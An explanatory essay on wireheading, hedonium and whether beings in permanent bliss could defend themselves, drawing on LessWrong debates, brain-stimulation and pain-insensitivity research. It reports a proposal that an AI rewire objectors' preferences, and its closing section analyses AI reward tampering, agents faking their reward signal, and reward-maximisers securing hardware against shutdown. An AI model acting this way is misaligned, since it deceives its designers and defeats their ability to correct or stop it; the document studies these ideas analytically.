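# Maximising happiness and the need for protection: wireheading, guardians and what we value

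## The problem: a world of pure bliss has no one to defend it

According to classical utilitarianism, the right act is the one that leads to the greatest total happiness. Philosophers and AI researchers have asked what a very powerful agent would do if it took that theory literally. A common answer is that it would stop improving lives in the ordinary way and produce pleasure directly, in as many minds as its resources allowed. But beings who experience only pleasure may be unable to notice a danger or act against it, in which case their happiness would last only until a danger came along.

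Suppose engineers build a machine whose only goal is to maximise total happiness, and it becomes powerful enough to pursue that goal without help. It puts every human and animal brain into permanent bliss. It dismantles the observatories, laboratories and rockets, which no longer give anyone pleasure, and turns their materials into more blissful minds. Finally, it converts its own hardware. Eighty years later, an asteroid is on course for the planet. The old civilisation could have detected and deflected it, but now nobody is watching for asteroids, and nobody would be troubled to learn of this one.

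In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) starts from a similar case, in which a programmer wants an AI to promote a human value, such as happiness, and must express it as a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes). He adds that justice or freedom would raise similar issues. But the need for defence seems to be a special problem for happiness, because a world in which nobody does anything is easier to imagine as pleasant than as just.

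### The terms

Hedonism about value holds that only pleasant experience is good in itself and only unpleasant experience is bad in itself. A hedonist therefore counts a friendship as good only for the pleasant experience it brings. Aggregate happiness is the sum of pleasant minus unpleasant experience over all beings and all times. For example, an hour of toothache today and two equally intense hours of delight in a thousand years add up to one hour's worth of delight. A maximand is the quantity that an agent tries to make as large as possible, or should according to a moral theory. The maximand is profit for the textbook firm and aggregate happiness for the machine described above.

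Something has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable as a means to something else. For the hedonist, comfort has intrinsic value, while a dentist's drill and a telescope that spots asteroids have only instrumental value.

Wireheading means producing pleasure in a feeling mind by acting directly on its brain or code, regardless of what happens in the outside world. For example, an electrode might make a starving man feel well fed. Uniform bliss is constant maximum pleasure, so someone in it feels the same whether or not their house is on fire.

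Hedonium is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources, for instance a planet of processors that run nothing but euphoria. *Hedonium*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the word to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman, who also defined "dolorium", the counterpart for pain. Many writers use "utilitronium" for the same thing, though the word can also cover whatever a theory treats as ultimately valuable, such as satisfied preferences. A guardian is any agent whose task is to protect happy beings from threats, such as a soldier or a computer that watches for asteroids.

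### The argument

With these terms the difficulty fits into five steps:

1. Only happiness has intrinsic value, and its total should be as large as possible.
2. The largest total comes from putting all resources into bliss.
3. Beings in bliss do not defend themselves.
4. Sooner or later something destroys undefended bliss.
5. So an agent that follows the maximand literally defeats it.

The argument depends heavily on the word "all" in premise 2. If all resources go into producing bliss, none are left for a guardian, and if the blissful do not stand guard either, the first serious threat will destroy them. Aggregate happiness is summed over all times, so the total loses every year of pleasure they would otherwise have had.

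"Sooner or later" is not quite enough to support the conclusion, because defended worlds end too. If the chance of destruction is at least *p* in every year, the chance of lasting *n* years is at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero however small *p* is. Defence is worthwhile only if it extends the world's life enough to make up for the happiness lost in providing it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an unguarded world yields 100 units of happiness a year and runs a constant 1 per cent annual risk of destruction. It lasts 100 years on average and yields an expected 10,000 units. A second world devotes a tenth of its resources to guardians and yields 90 units a year. If the guardians cut the risk to 0.1 per cent, it lasts 1,000 years on average and yields an expected 90,000 units. If they cut it only to 0.95 per cent, the expected total is about 9,470, and the world would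 do better without them. Step 5 therefore requires defence to be reasonably effective as well as bliss to be fragile.

### The case for universal bliss

On 25 January 2010 denisbider, a user of the forum LessWrong, argued bluntly for premises 1 and 2 in a post called "Welcome to Heaven". Pearce (1995) had already defended a hedonist programme for technology in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, partly on negative utilitarian grounds, which give priority to ending suffering. The difference between negative and classical utilitarianism affects premise 2. According to *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019), a negative utilitarian has no duties left once suffering is gone, whereas a classical utilitarian seems committed to turning all accessible matter and energy into utilitronium, including human and nonhuman animals.

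denisbider began with three things that people pursue: exploring the complexity that already exists, creating new complexity, and pleasure. Exploring and creating are worth having, on this account, because of an enjoyable mental process that comes with them. Once a friendly AI (LessWrong's name for a superintelligence that reliably serves good ends) can rewire brains, it can supply the enjoyment without the exploring. Direct stimulation is also the cheapest way to supply it. So a utilitarian AI should use all available resources to make as many beings as possible and put each of them into permanent, ultimate enjoyment. An AI that built environments for people to play in would be spending resources that could sustain more blissful creatures. As for people who do not want this, the AI can change their preferences so that they do.

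denisbider's reasoning about efficiency can be taken further. A human brain is unlikely to be the most efficient producer of pleasure, so an AI that cared only about total pleasure would have reason to replace people instead of pleasing them, as one commenter under the post pointed out. Bostrom describes a hedonist AI that fills the universe with euphoric digital minds and, to save resources, leaves out every faculty that pleasure does not require. It might simulate only the reward circuitry and leave out memory. By the same test, it would also leave out perception and planning. Premise 3 would then no longer rest on a guess about how blissful creatures behave, because the most efficient blissful minds would lack the faculties they need to defend themselves.

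For human beings the premise needs evidence, and the available evidence suggests a slow decline more than sudden helplessness. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) suggests that new drugs, brain stimulation, addictive games and, later, AI might lead people to withdraw from work and other outside activities, including having children and looking after their own health. The paper presents this only as a possibility, and accepts that such technologies could also make life more interesting. A comment under *Why no wireheading*, a LessWrong post of June 2011, gives a mechanism. Its writer saw no real objection to simulating the taste of good food, because a semblance of pleasure is pleasure. But evolution also made people enjoy acquiring knowledge, strength and social skill, which they need to get other things. The commenter objected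 that "The semblance of power is not power", since thorough wireheading would let someone delight in abilities he did not have.

Premise 4 has weaker support. Even a small risk adds up over very long periods if it is constant, but it need not be. Hedonium spread across many stars would survive any single asteroid, and a machine that had left no rivals behind would have no enemies nearby. It is an open question whether these conditions would protect an undefended region of bliss for billions of years, which is a separate question from whether it could survive on a crowded planet.

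### The guardian in "Welcome to Heaven"

denisbider did not overlook safety. People recoil from permanent bliss, the post suggests, because of emotions that suit the present world, where those who fail to master their environment suffer for it. In a world with a friendly AI, the AI does the mastering. It can keep everyone safe until the end of the universe, and pleasure is "no longer a trap".

denisbider accepted that blissful people would come to harm without protection, and proposed an AI guardian to protect them. But the energy and matter the guardian uses cannot also go into bliss, so the recommendation to use all available resources for the blissful is not quite accurate. denisbider does not discuss how large the guardian's share would be, whether it would feel anything, or what would keep it at its task once the people it served had stopped checking.

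The post drew 246 comments, most of them about whether anyone should want such a future. One exchange came close to the question of defence. A commenter claimed that utilitarianism demands replacing people with something that turns resources into value more effectively, and another asked why such a thing would be any better at seizing resources. The first commenter conceded the weakness and replied that an agent has to switch at some point from capturing resources to using them to create good experiences. Nobody in the exchange said when the agent should switch, or what happens if a competitor never does.

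Another commenter imagined himself about to fall off a cliff. He would want a rescuer to satisfy their urge to help by pulling him back, not by altering their own brain to believe they had. Similarly, he would rather eat than feel fed while his cells starved.

### Three ways to resist the conclusion

Since the five-step argument is valid, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Some hedonists reject premise 3 and hold that happy beings can stay alert. According to *Wirehead Hedonism*, an essay on Pearce's website HedWeb, even the crudest drugs that act on dopamine tend to increase exploration, willpower and the range of things an animal finds rewarding. This is evidence against the idea that pleasure in itself makes creatures passive. It is weaker evidence about uniform bliss, because an animal on such a drug still perceives its surroundings and finds some things more rewarding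 than others.

The day after "Welcome to Heaven" appeared, Sotala (2010) answered a comment on it by Wei Dai, a regular forum contributor. The post, *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, supports the same solution with a different argument. Sotala pointed out that enjoying something and wanting to seek it out depend on separate systems in the brain, and that the rats famous for stimulating their own brains were probably driven by wanting. Engineers could therefore wirehead a person so that she wanted nothing else, was indifferent to whether the pleasure continued, or enjoyed every minute but still wanted it to stop. If so, bliss alone doesn't determine how people will act, and a designer might leave their motive for self-defence in place.

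A hedonist can challenge premise 2. Aggregate happiness is a sum over all times. Putting every resource into bliss gives the most happiness at a given moment, but it may make that sum much smaller, as the invented figures above suggest. On this reading, a consistent maximiser would devote resources to telescopes and guards because it cares about happiness, and the machine in the asteroid case was mistaken about its own goal. This reply leaves hedonism intact, but the hedonist must still explain how many resources to devote to protection and who or what would do the guarding.

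The remaining reply denies premise 1: people value things other than happiness, and a world of pure bliss would lack them even if it lasted for ever. The standard argument for this reply is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers any experience one likes in exchange for contact with reality. Many of denisbider's critics replied this way. Dai observed that most utilitarians on the forum wanted to satisfy people's preferences rather than maximise pleasure. Another commenter spelled out the conditions behind denisbider's claim, saying that it holds for an altruist who adds up totals, counts only pleasure, and sees no moral difference between creating a happy being and keeping one alive. A third argued that, for someone who values independence, a friendly AI ought to guard people against wireheading as it would against any other existential threat.

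Dai suggested that people who have never experienced wireheading might be wrong about not wanting it, and that an AI might work out that they would choose it if they knew what it felt like. Sotala answered with the reverse case. If someone were rewired to be in excruciating pain and to strive to stay in it, his later approval would not show that he had been mistaken beforehand, or that the procedure was acceptable. Dai replied that he meant giving people new information, not changing their brains. In his example, you choose between two unfamiliar ice creams and pick the red one because you like red, but an AI tells you that you would prefer the taste of the blue one. Sotala agreed that he would switch, but said that someone who wanted the best ice cream that was not blue would have no reason to. He thought that many people felt this way about wireheading.

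Hedonists have not found this persuasive. *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* asks whether anyone would, or should, want to end an ecstasy far beyond the best human experience. A commenter under *What I did in the hedonium shockwave*, another LessWrong post, asks why a superintelligence should respect property rights when it could improve well-being directly. The commenter compares the case to putting down an incurably ill pet, which few people oppose for the sake of the animal's autonomy. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because most people who refuse bliss are not dying in pain as the pet is.

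It is also unclear how many of the refusals rest on values other than happiness. The commenter who wanted a real rescue at the cliff edge said he would accept wireheading in a world where everything worth doing would get done at least as well without him. So at least part of his objection was that somebody has to keep watch.

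## Does permanent pleasure remove the ability to protect oneself?

Nobody has observed a creature in permanent bliss, so any evidence that such a creature couldn't protect itself is indirect. Some comes from rats and patients who could stimulate their own brains at will, and some from people who feel little or no pain and so lack one of the body's main warnings.

Self-protection requires several abilities. To escape a house fire, people have to notice it, treat it as more urgent than whatever they are doing, and know the way out. A pleasant state of mind might remove one of these abilities without affecting the others.

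### Rats that worked for brain stimulation

In the early 1950s, a leading theory in psychology held that animals learn only what relieves a discomfort, such as hunger or pain. James Olds found evidence against it almost by accident. He sent a half-second current through a wire in a rat's brain each time the rat entered one corner of its enclosure. He later recalled in his article *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* that the rat kept coming back to the corner and stayed there after the third stimulation.

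Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, let 15 rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. Each rat had an electrode in one region of the brain. The lever turned on the current for three hours a day, then was switched off for half an hour. Olds and Milner counted the share of 30-second periods in which a rat responded at least once. SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, give the results. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, responded in 75 to 92 per cent of periods when the lever worked and in 6 to 21 per cent when it did not. Two rats with electrodes elsewhere never responded while the lever worked but responded in 21 to 31 per cent of periods once it was off, which suggests that they disliked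 the current.

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported on rats that had the lever for longer. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a region that helps to control hunger and other drives, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward seemed to have enough after a while. One pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the lever for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the lever all day. The strength of the compulsion therefore depended heavily on where the electrode was.

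These rats were all alert and active. After the first shock at a strong site, a rat sniffed in every corner and handled whatever was in its way until it hit the pedal again. Olds also trained hungry rats to run a maze with brain stimulation as the only reward. Their average time on the first run of the day fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. They had received no current since the day before, so they were learning the maze and remembering it overnight. *Dopamine and Beyond*, a review of research on brain stimulation and depression, describes a rat working for stimulation as the mirror image of a depressed patient, because it is full of energy and expects good things to happen.

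Stimulation changed the rats' priorities. Olds let well-fed rats stimulate themselves three times at one end of a box, then they had to cross an electrified grid to get three more stimulations at the other end. He increased the shock to their feet until they refused to cross. They tolerated much stronger shocks than rats that had not eaten for a day would tolerate for food. In his later article, Olds reported that they tolerated four times as much. The rats could still feel the grid, since they eventually stopped, but the pain had less influence on what they did.

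Hunger also had less influence. Nobody observed Olds and Milner's rats starving to death at the lever, though many accounts claim they did. Turchin and Denkenberger say in their introduction that the rats eventually died of exhaustion, but later in the same paper they correct this, saying that the experimenters killed the rats to examine their brains. The evidence for self-starvation comes from other studies. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, let food-deprived rats press for food or for stimulation. Olds described an experiment of this kind in which rats had 45 minutes a day at the food pedal, just enough for a healthy meal. When he added a stimulation pedal, they gave up food almost entirely and would have died if the experimenter had not stepped in.

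The short mealtime matters. In 1964 Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer reported that rats with food always available could stimulate themselves around the clock for weeks and still eat and sleep enough to maintain their weight. A self-stimulating rat seems able to look after itself when its needs can wait until it pauses, but it is in danger when it has only a short time to respond, as with many serious threats.

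### Wanting and liking

A rat's lever-pressing shows only that it wants the current, not that intense pleasure makes animals neglect themselves. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits Olds and Milner with having "brought pleasure into the brain", but their own definition of reward was more cautious. In a passage quoted in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, they call stimulation rewarding if an animal will give it to itself frequently and regularly when allowed to. Olds did think his first rat looked happy, and joked that he had learned the language of rats.

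The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since the 1990s that reward has separable parts. "Liking" is the pleasure itself, such as the enjoyment of a sweet taste. "Wanting" is the pull that makes an animal approach something and work for it. Animals mostly want what they like, but one can occur without the other, as Sotala's argument assumed. Wanting relies heavily on dopamine, a chemical messenger. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, later research on self-stimulation helped build a consensus that dopamine neurons are crucial to that behaviour too.

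Berridge and Robinson set out the evidence in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998). Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, much as human babies do, and gape at bitter tastes. When experimenters destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and would have starved without artificial feeding. But when sugar was put in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as before. So they still liked food that they no longer wanted. Berridge and Valenstein had found the reverse in 1991, when electric current in the hypothalamus made rats eat greedily but did not make them show more signs of pleasure at the taste of sugar.

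Several older results fit this account. According to *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), every rat that ate when the current came on also stimulated itself at a high rate, and going without food often made the rats press more. If the current had felt like a satisfying meal, we would expect them to eat less. Olds also reported behaviour that is hard to describe as blissful. In experiments by Warren Roberts, there were sites where an animal would work to turn the current on and then work quickly to turn it off. In other cases, the animal pressed very rapidly while it was in the box but escaped if it could find a way out.

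These findings don't prove that the rats felt no pleasure. Olds pointed out that a stimulus can both arouse an appetite and be enjoyable, sexual stimulation for example. Reports from people are also mixed. According to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, Heath reported in 1964 that stimulating the septal region sexually aroused 54 patients to varying degrees, though none had an orgasm. Researchers still disagree about whether stimulating that region in animals produces pleasure or only a craving for more.

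The rats may have neglected food because they wanted the current too much, rather than because they liked it. If so, an engineer who could produce bliss through liking alone would not necessarily cause the same neglect.

### A patient who neglected herself

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, which relays signals from the body to the rest of the brain. Surgeons had implanted the electrode to treat chronic pain, and she could adjust the current with a dial. Soon after the operation she noticed that the stimulation also gave her erotic sensations. These were strongest when she ran the current continuously at 75 per cent of the maximum, with short bursts at full strength, but the stimulation never brought her to orgasm.

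She kept using it despite episodes of a racing heart and neurological symptoms. At the worst times she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the fingertip that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get more current. In the last two years that the report covers, she had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself and was almost completely inactive.

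Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. The case is not good evidence about bliss, because the patient had frequent attacks of anxiety and so was not enjoying uniform pleasure. A hedonist adding up her experiences might well find that the device had made her life worse. She was also only one patient, and she had a serious pain condition. Olds claimed that other patients who had stimulated themselves were in a far better and happier condition than drugs had ever achieved, but he gave no figures.

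The woman seems to have kept her judgement after losing her self-control. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but after a short break she demanded it back each time. She could see the danger and knew what to do about it. She appointed her family as guardians, but they failed to protect her because she could overrule them.

### Living without pain

A state of pure pleasure would contain no pain, even if it involved no craving. Pain makes people pull away from whatever is injuring them, rest the injured part while it heals and avoid the same thing next time. Some people have never felt pain, and their lives show how far people can protect themselves without it.

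James Cox and colleagues (2006), in *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, studied six children from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain anywhere in their bodies. The research began with a ten-year-old boy who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died after jumping off a roof around his fourteenth birthday, before the researchers could examine him. All six children studied had injured their lips or tongues by biting themselves when they were small, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had had broken bones or bone infections, which their families or doctors sometimes discovered only because the child limped.

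Cox and colleagues traced the condition to mutations in the gene SCN9A. This gene encodes a sodium channel, a pore in the cell membrane that injury-detecting nerve cells need in order to fire. The children had normal intelligence and could still feel touch, warmth, cold and pressure. They were not in bliss, and could presumably be sad or frightened like other children. Pain was the only kind of unpleasant experience they lacked, but its absence was enough to put them in constant danger.

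Jo Cameron, a retired teacher from Scotland, has fared much better. Researchers learned of her in her sixties, after she needed hardly any painkillers following a hand operation that patients usually find very painful. Doctors had earlier found severe damage in one of her hips, which had not hurt. Abdella Habib and colleagues (2019) described her case in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide concentrations and pain insensitivity*. She had often cut and burned herself without feeling it, and sometimes noticed a burn only when she smelled it. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and described herself as forgetful.

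Habib and colleagues found two genetic changes that reduce the activity of FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. The body makes anandamide, which acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis, and Cameron had unusually high levels of it. One change removed part of a neighbouring stretch of DNA, which the team named FAAH-OUT. In 2023 Hajar Mikaeili and colleagues showed in cell experiments that FAAH-OUT helps keep FAAH active, and that disrupting FAAH-OUT also alters the activity of genes involved in wound healing and mood.

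Cameron comes closest in this literature to the happy person hedonists imagine. She worked, married, raised children and reached her sixties without knowing that she was unusual, which counts strongly against the idea that someone who hardly suffers must be helpless. But she lived in a peaceful country with good hospitals, where other people dealt with most threats, and even there she lost a hip to damage that pain would have revealed earlier. A single case can't show how a population of people like her would manage in a war or a famine.

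### Paul Brand's artificial alarm

If pain is useful as a warning, perhaps a device could give the same warning without the suffering. The surgeon Paul Brand spent years trying to build one, and described the attempt in *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), written with Philip Yancey.

Brand treated people with leprosy, first in India and later at a hospital in Carville, Louisiana. Leprosy destroys nerves, and many doctors believed that it also made fingers and toes rot away. Brand came to think that patients were losing them mainly through injuries they did not feel. Once, when he was struggling with a rusty padlock, a boy with leprosy took the key and turned it easily. Brand then saw blood, and found that the key had cut the boy's finger to the bone. Pain would have made a healthy person stop long before pressing that hard.

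At Carville, Brand and a team of engineers tried to replace the missing signal. They put small pressure sensors into gloves and socks, connected to a device that played sounds through a hearing aid. Ordinary pressure produced a hum, and more dangerous pressure produced louder, more alarming noises. The team also tried flashing lights.

The alarm gave patients the information they needed, but they often ignored it. A patient turning a screwdriver too hard would hear the warning and carry on because he wanted to finish the job. Brand decided that the signal had to hurt. Since the patients' hands were numb, the team delivered an electric shock to the armpit, where they could still feel it. This made them stop. But some patients switched the system off before doing something they knew would trigger a shock, then switched it back on afterwards. Brand concluded that a working alarm would have to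 be both unpleasant and beyond the patient's control.

He also noticed that patients resented the shocks as punishment for breaking a rule, rather than experiencing them as information about their own hands. The sensors were expensive and kept failing, and it was difficult to decide when they should go off, because a pressure that does no harm once can injure a foot after thousands of steps. The body adjusts to this by making inflamed skin more sensitive to pain. Brand eventually gave up the project.

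The painful version of the alarm also failed, because the patients could turn it off, whereas nobody can turn off the pain of a burn by deciding to. Brand's results suggest that an alarm needs some control over behaviour, which natural pain gets partly by being unpleasant. They don't show that only suffering can protect us, although people often cite the story as proof of this. A glove that locked when the pressure was too high would have stopped the man with the screwdriver without causing any feeling. Brand's account is also a memoir, and he did not compare patients who had the alarm with similar patients who did not.

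Caroline Abbott and colleagues later made that comparison in *Innovative intelligent insole system reduces diabetic foot ulcer recurrence at plantar sites* (2019). They studied people whose feet were numb from diabetes and who had already had a foot ulcer. All of them wore insoles that measured pressure, but only one group received smartwatch alerts when the pressure stayed too high. Among the 58 patients who completed the trial, those without alerts developed ten ulcers in 8,638 days of follow-up, and those with alerts developed four in 11,835 days. The rate of ulcers was 71 per cent lower in the group that received alerts, although with so few ulcers the true effect could be much smaller.

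The smartwatch seems to have worked without causing pain. One possible reason is that these patients had already had an ulcer and badly wanted to avoid another. They could also usually respond by shifting their weight or resting for a few minutes, which is much easier than abandoning a job half done. A painless alarm may therefore protect people who care about the danger, as long as responding is easy. It is likely to fail when responding means giving up something they want more.

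### From one person to a civilisation

The rats had an experimenter to save them and the patient had a family, but if a whole society were in the same condition, there might be nobody outside it to help. Turchin and Denkenberger examine this possibility, relying mostly on evidence about drugs.

They point out that alcohol raised death rates in Russia in the second half of the twentieth century, and that about 49,000 Americans died of opiate overdoses in 2017. They also describe a 1976 study by Johanson and colleagues in which monkeys could inject themselves with stimulants at almost any time. Most of those with access to cocaine or amphetamines lived for less than five days. But three of the five monkeys on another stimulant, diethylpropion, survived the whole experiment, which lasted about a month, and one animal was eating normally again by the thirteenth day.

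Turchin and Denkenberger accept that past addictions never came close to destroying civilisation. They argue that societies survived because addictions spread slowly enough for people to respond, or affected only a small part of the population. A new form of wireheading could be worse if people could pass it on as knowledge alone, for example as a new setting for an implant they already had. It would be especially dangerous if it looked harmless at first, led users to ever higher doses and gave them a reason to recruit others. The resulting decline might leave humanity open to some other disaster.

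This argument has several problems. Opiates kill mainly by stopping people's breathing, so these deaths are weak evidence about how pleasure affects the will to live, and Turchin and Denkenberger say that electrical stimulation would probably not have this effect on breathing. They also note that most people never try hard drugs even though they could get them, and that a wide choice of pleasures protects people from getting stuck on a single one. In the long run, natural selection would favour those who resist. They conclude that wireheading is unlikely to cause extinction directly, since not everyone would take it up at once. When Turchin posted the paper on a forum, he added that the analysis still needed feedback.

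Most of these reassurances assume that people take up wireheading one by one and by choice. They would not apply to the future proposed in "Welcome to Heaven", in which an AI puts everyone into the same state and changes the preferences of anyone who objects. No abstainers would be left to keep society running or for natural selection to favour. So the argument is fairly weak as a prediction about drugs and implants, but stronger as a warning about bliss that a single authority provides for everyone.

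Turchin and Denkenberger do not oppose all wireheading. They think a good version would improve mood without leaving people able only to stare at things. But they think even this version should be under the control of a guardian, "some paternalistic entity".

### Which abilities depend on which feelings

The premise that people in permanent bliss cannot defend themselves is most convincing for pleasure that comes with strong craving. Such pleasure leaves perception, memory and skill largely intact, at least at first. The rats learned mazes, and the patient knew how to modify her stimulator. But other needs lose their urgency, so a victim can see a threat, know what to do and still not respond.

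Freedom from pain does a different kind of damage. It mostly makes people less able to notice danger, and only danger inside or touching the body. Adults can make up for much of this by looking, remembering what doctors have told them and relying on other people, but small children can't because they haven't yet learned what is dangerous. Pain doesn't help people detect an approaching asteroid, so a painless society with working telescopes would be no worse at spotting one, though it might care less about the threat. Cameron's lack of anxiety did not stop her from running a household, but we can't tell from her life whether people like her would spend decades preparing for a disaster that had not yet happened.

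Uniform bliss is harder to judge because it goes further than any of these cases. A feeling that never changes cannot alert someone to a problem or reward them for fixing it. If they have also lost the ability to want things, they would be like the rats without dopamine, which enjoyed sugar but would have starved beside it. If they can still want things, they could act on a plan or a rule, and might defend themselves quite well against dangers they had already learned to take seriously. Brand's patients suggest where this would fail. They knew about the danger and were able to stop, but without pain to make them, they often preferred to finish what they were doing. A state that is always pleasant but varies in degree might restore some of the pressure to act.

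Hedonium is the one case that needs no experiments, since its designers would leave out the faculties for self-defence from the start.

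## Artificial agents that control their own reward

Unlike hedonium, an artificial agent with a permanently perfect score need not lack the abilities it needs to defend itself.

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that acts, receives a number called the reward after each action, and learns which actions bring the most reward. For example, a cleaning robot might receive 1 whenever its camera shows a clean floor and 0 otherwise. If the robot is clever enough, it may find that taping a photograph of a clean floor over the camera earns the same reward with less work. This is reward tampering, in which an agent takes control of the signal its designers built it to maximise. Many writers also call it wireheading, though the reward is only a number and the agent may feel nothing.

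Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether AIXI, his mathematical model of an ideal agent, would hack its reward system, much as people do with drugs. AIXI could learn any computable environment, but no computer could run it. Hutter answered "Likely no", because the agent would die and so collect little reward in the long run. This assumes that tampering makes an agent worse at staying alive, as drugs often do to people. Hutter also cited a 2011 paper that argued tampering need not have this effect.

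### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) let agents modelled on AIXI change their own inputs.

At each step *t* the agent takes an action *a*ₜ and receives an observation *o*ₜ. Its history *h* is the record of its actions and observations so far. A utility function *u*(*h*) assigns a value to each history, and a horizon function *w*(*t*, *k*) sets how much weight the agent at step *t* gives to utility at a later step *k*. The agent picks the action with the highest expected sum of weighted utility, Σ *w*(*t*, *k*) · *u*(*h*ₖ), given its beliefs about its environment.

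A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent alter what reaches its senses. It is written as a function *d*: *O* → *O*, which turns one observation into another. The agent's action now has two parts, one that acts on the world and one that is a program for the box. If the world produces the observation *o*ᵉₜ, the agent receives *o*ₜ = *d*(*o*ᵉₜ). At the start, the box passes every observation through unchanged.

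Ring and Orseau compared four agents:

| Agent | Utility in symbols | Utility in words | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | *u*(*h*) = *r*ₜ | The latest reward, a number from 0 to 1 that forms part of the observation | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | *u*(*h*) = 1 if *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ show success at step *t*, otherwise 0 | 1 when the agent's observations show that it has reached its goal | Yes |
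| Prediction-seeking | *u*(*h*) = 1 if the agent predicted *o*ₜ, otherwise 0 | 1 for every correct prediction of the next observation | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | *u*(*h*) = −*ρ*(*h*), where *ρ* is the agent's prior probability | Higher the more possible environments the history rules out | Not consistently |

The reinforcement learning agent can program the box to show a reward of 1 for ever. Suppose the agent assigns probability *P* to the box existing, and expects an average reward of *r̄* per step if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least *P* per step. Not using it gives at most *P* · *r̄* + (1 − *P*), which assumes the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box if *P* > 1/(2 − *r̄*). For example, if *r̄* is 0.5, it will use the box if it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

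The goal-seeking agent makes the box display the shortest series of observations that counts as success, because its horizon function halves the value of success with every step of delay. The prediction-seeking agent makes the box display something easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent keeps returning to the real world, since it can learn little from a box it programmed itself.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that these arguments are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves mostly call them "arguments".

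### An agent that can die

These agents lose nothing by using the box, because nothing can destroy them. Ring and Orseau next put each agent's code inside the environment, which could read and overwrite the code. They also defined a survival agent, whose only task is to keep its original code. Its utility is *u*ₜ = 1 if *c*ₜ = *c*₀ and 0 otherwise, where *c*₀ is the original code and *c*ₜ is the code at step *t*. This agent generally has no reason to use the delusion box, because false observations contain no information about threats to its code. It would use the box only in an unusual environment that modified agents for not using the box.

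The reinforcement learning agent still maximises reward, but Ring and Orseau found a case in which its best behaviour is identical to the survival agent's. They supposed that the environment could replace the agent's code only with a "simpleton" program, which always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. The original code sets the reward to 1 while it is running, but once the simpleton replaces it, the reward stays at 0. The agent therefore gets full reward exactly when its code is intact, so it maximises reward by surviving.

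The argument requires the agent to fake its reward while still observing the world. This is possible because an observation contains both a reward and other information, and the agent needs to overwrite only the reward. Ring and Orseau contrast this with human drug use, which damages people's ability to reason and take in information.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are closer to the drug user, because they have to replace their own observations, so using the box blinds them. A prediction-seeking agent needs to look at the world to avoid danger, but looking leads to prediction errors. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then turn on the box.

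### Present reward and total reward

How an agent behaves after tampering also depends on how far ahead it counts rewards. An agent that maximises only the reward at the next step cannot improve on that reward once it is 1. It then has no reason to respond to a threat unless the threat would interrupt the signal immediately.

Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, ended up doing nothing for a different reason. It could rewrite its own rules, and Lenat often found it inactive in the morning. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) recounts that the program's goal had changed so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, which meant it could meet the new goal by doing nothing for the rest of the night.

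An agent that maximises the sum of its future rewards has much more to protect. It would lose every later reward if it were shut down, so it has reason to secure its hardware, its power supply and the signal itself. Tyler's essay *The Wirehead Problem* compares such agents to heroin addicts, who still need money for their next dose and may turn to crime to get it.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an agent has fixed its reward at 1 per step and runs a 1 per cent risk of permanent shutdown at each step. Its expected total is 1/0.01 = 100. A defensive action that gives up 10 units of reward and halves the risk would raise this to 1/0.005 − 10 = 190. But if the agent counted only the next 50 steps, it would expect about 39.5 units without the defence and 34.3 with it, so it would not take the action. The defence raises the expected total only if the agent counts at least 77 steps.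 If the defence instead takes ten steps, during which the agent earns nothing and still faces the old risk, the expected total with no limit on the steps counted is about 181.

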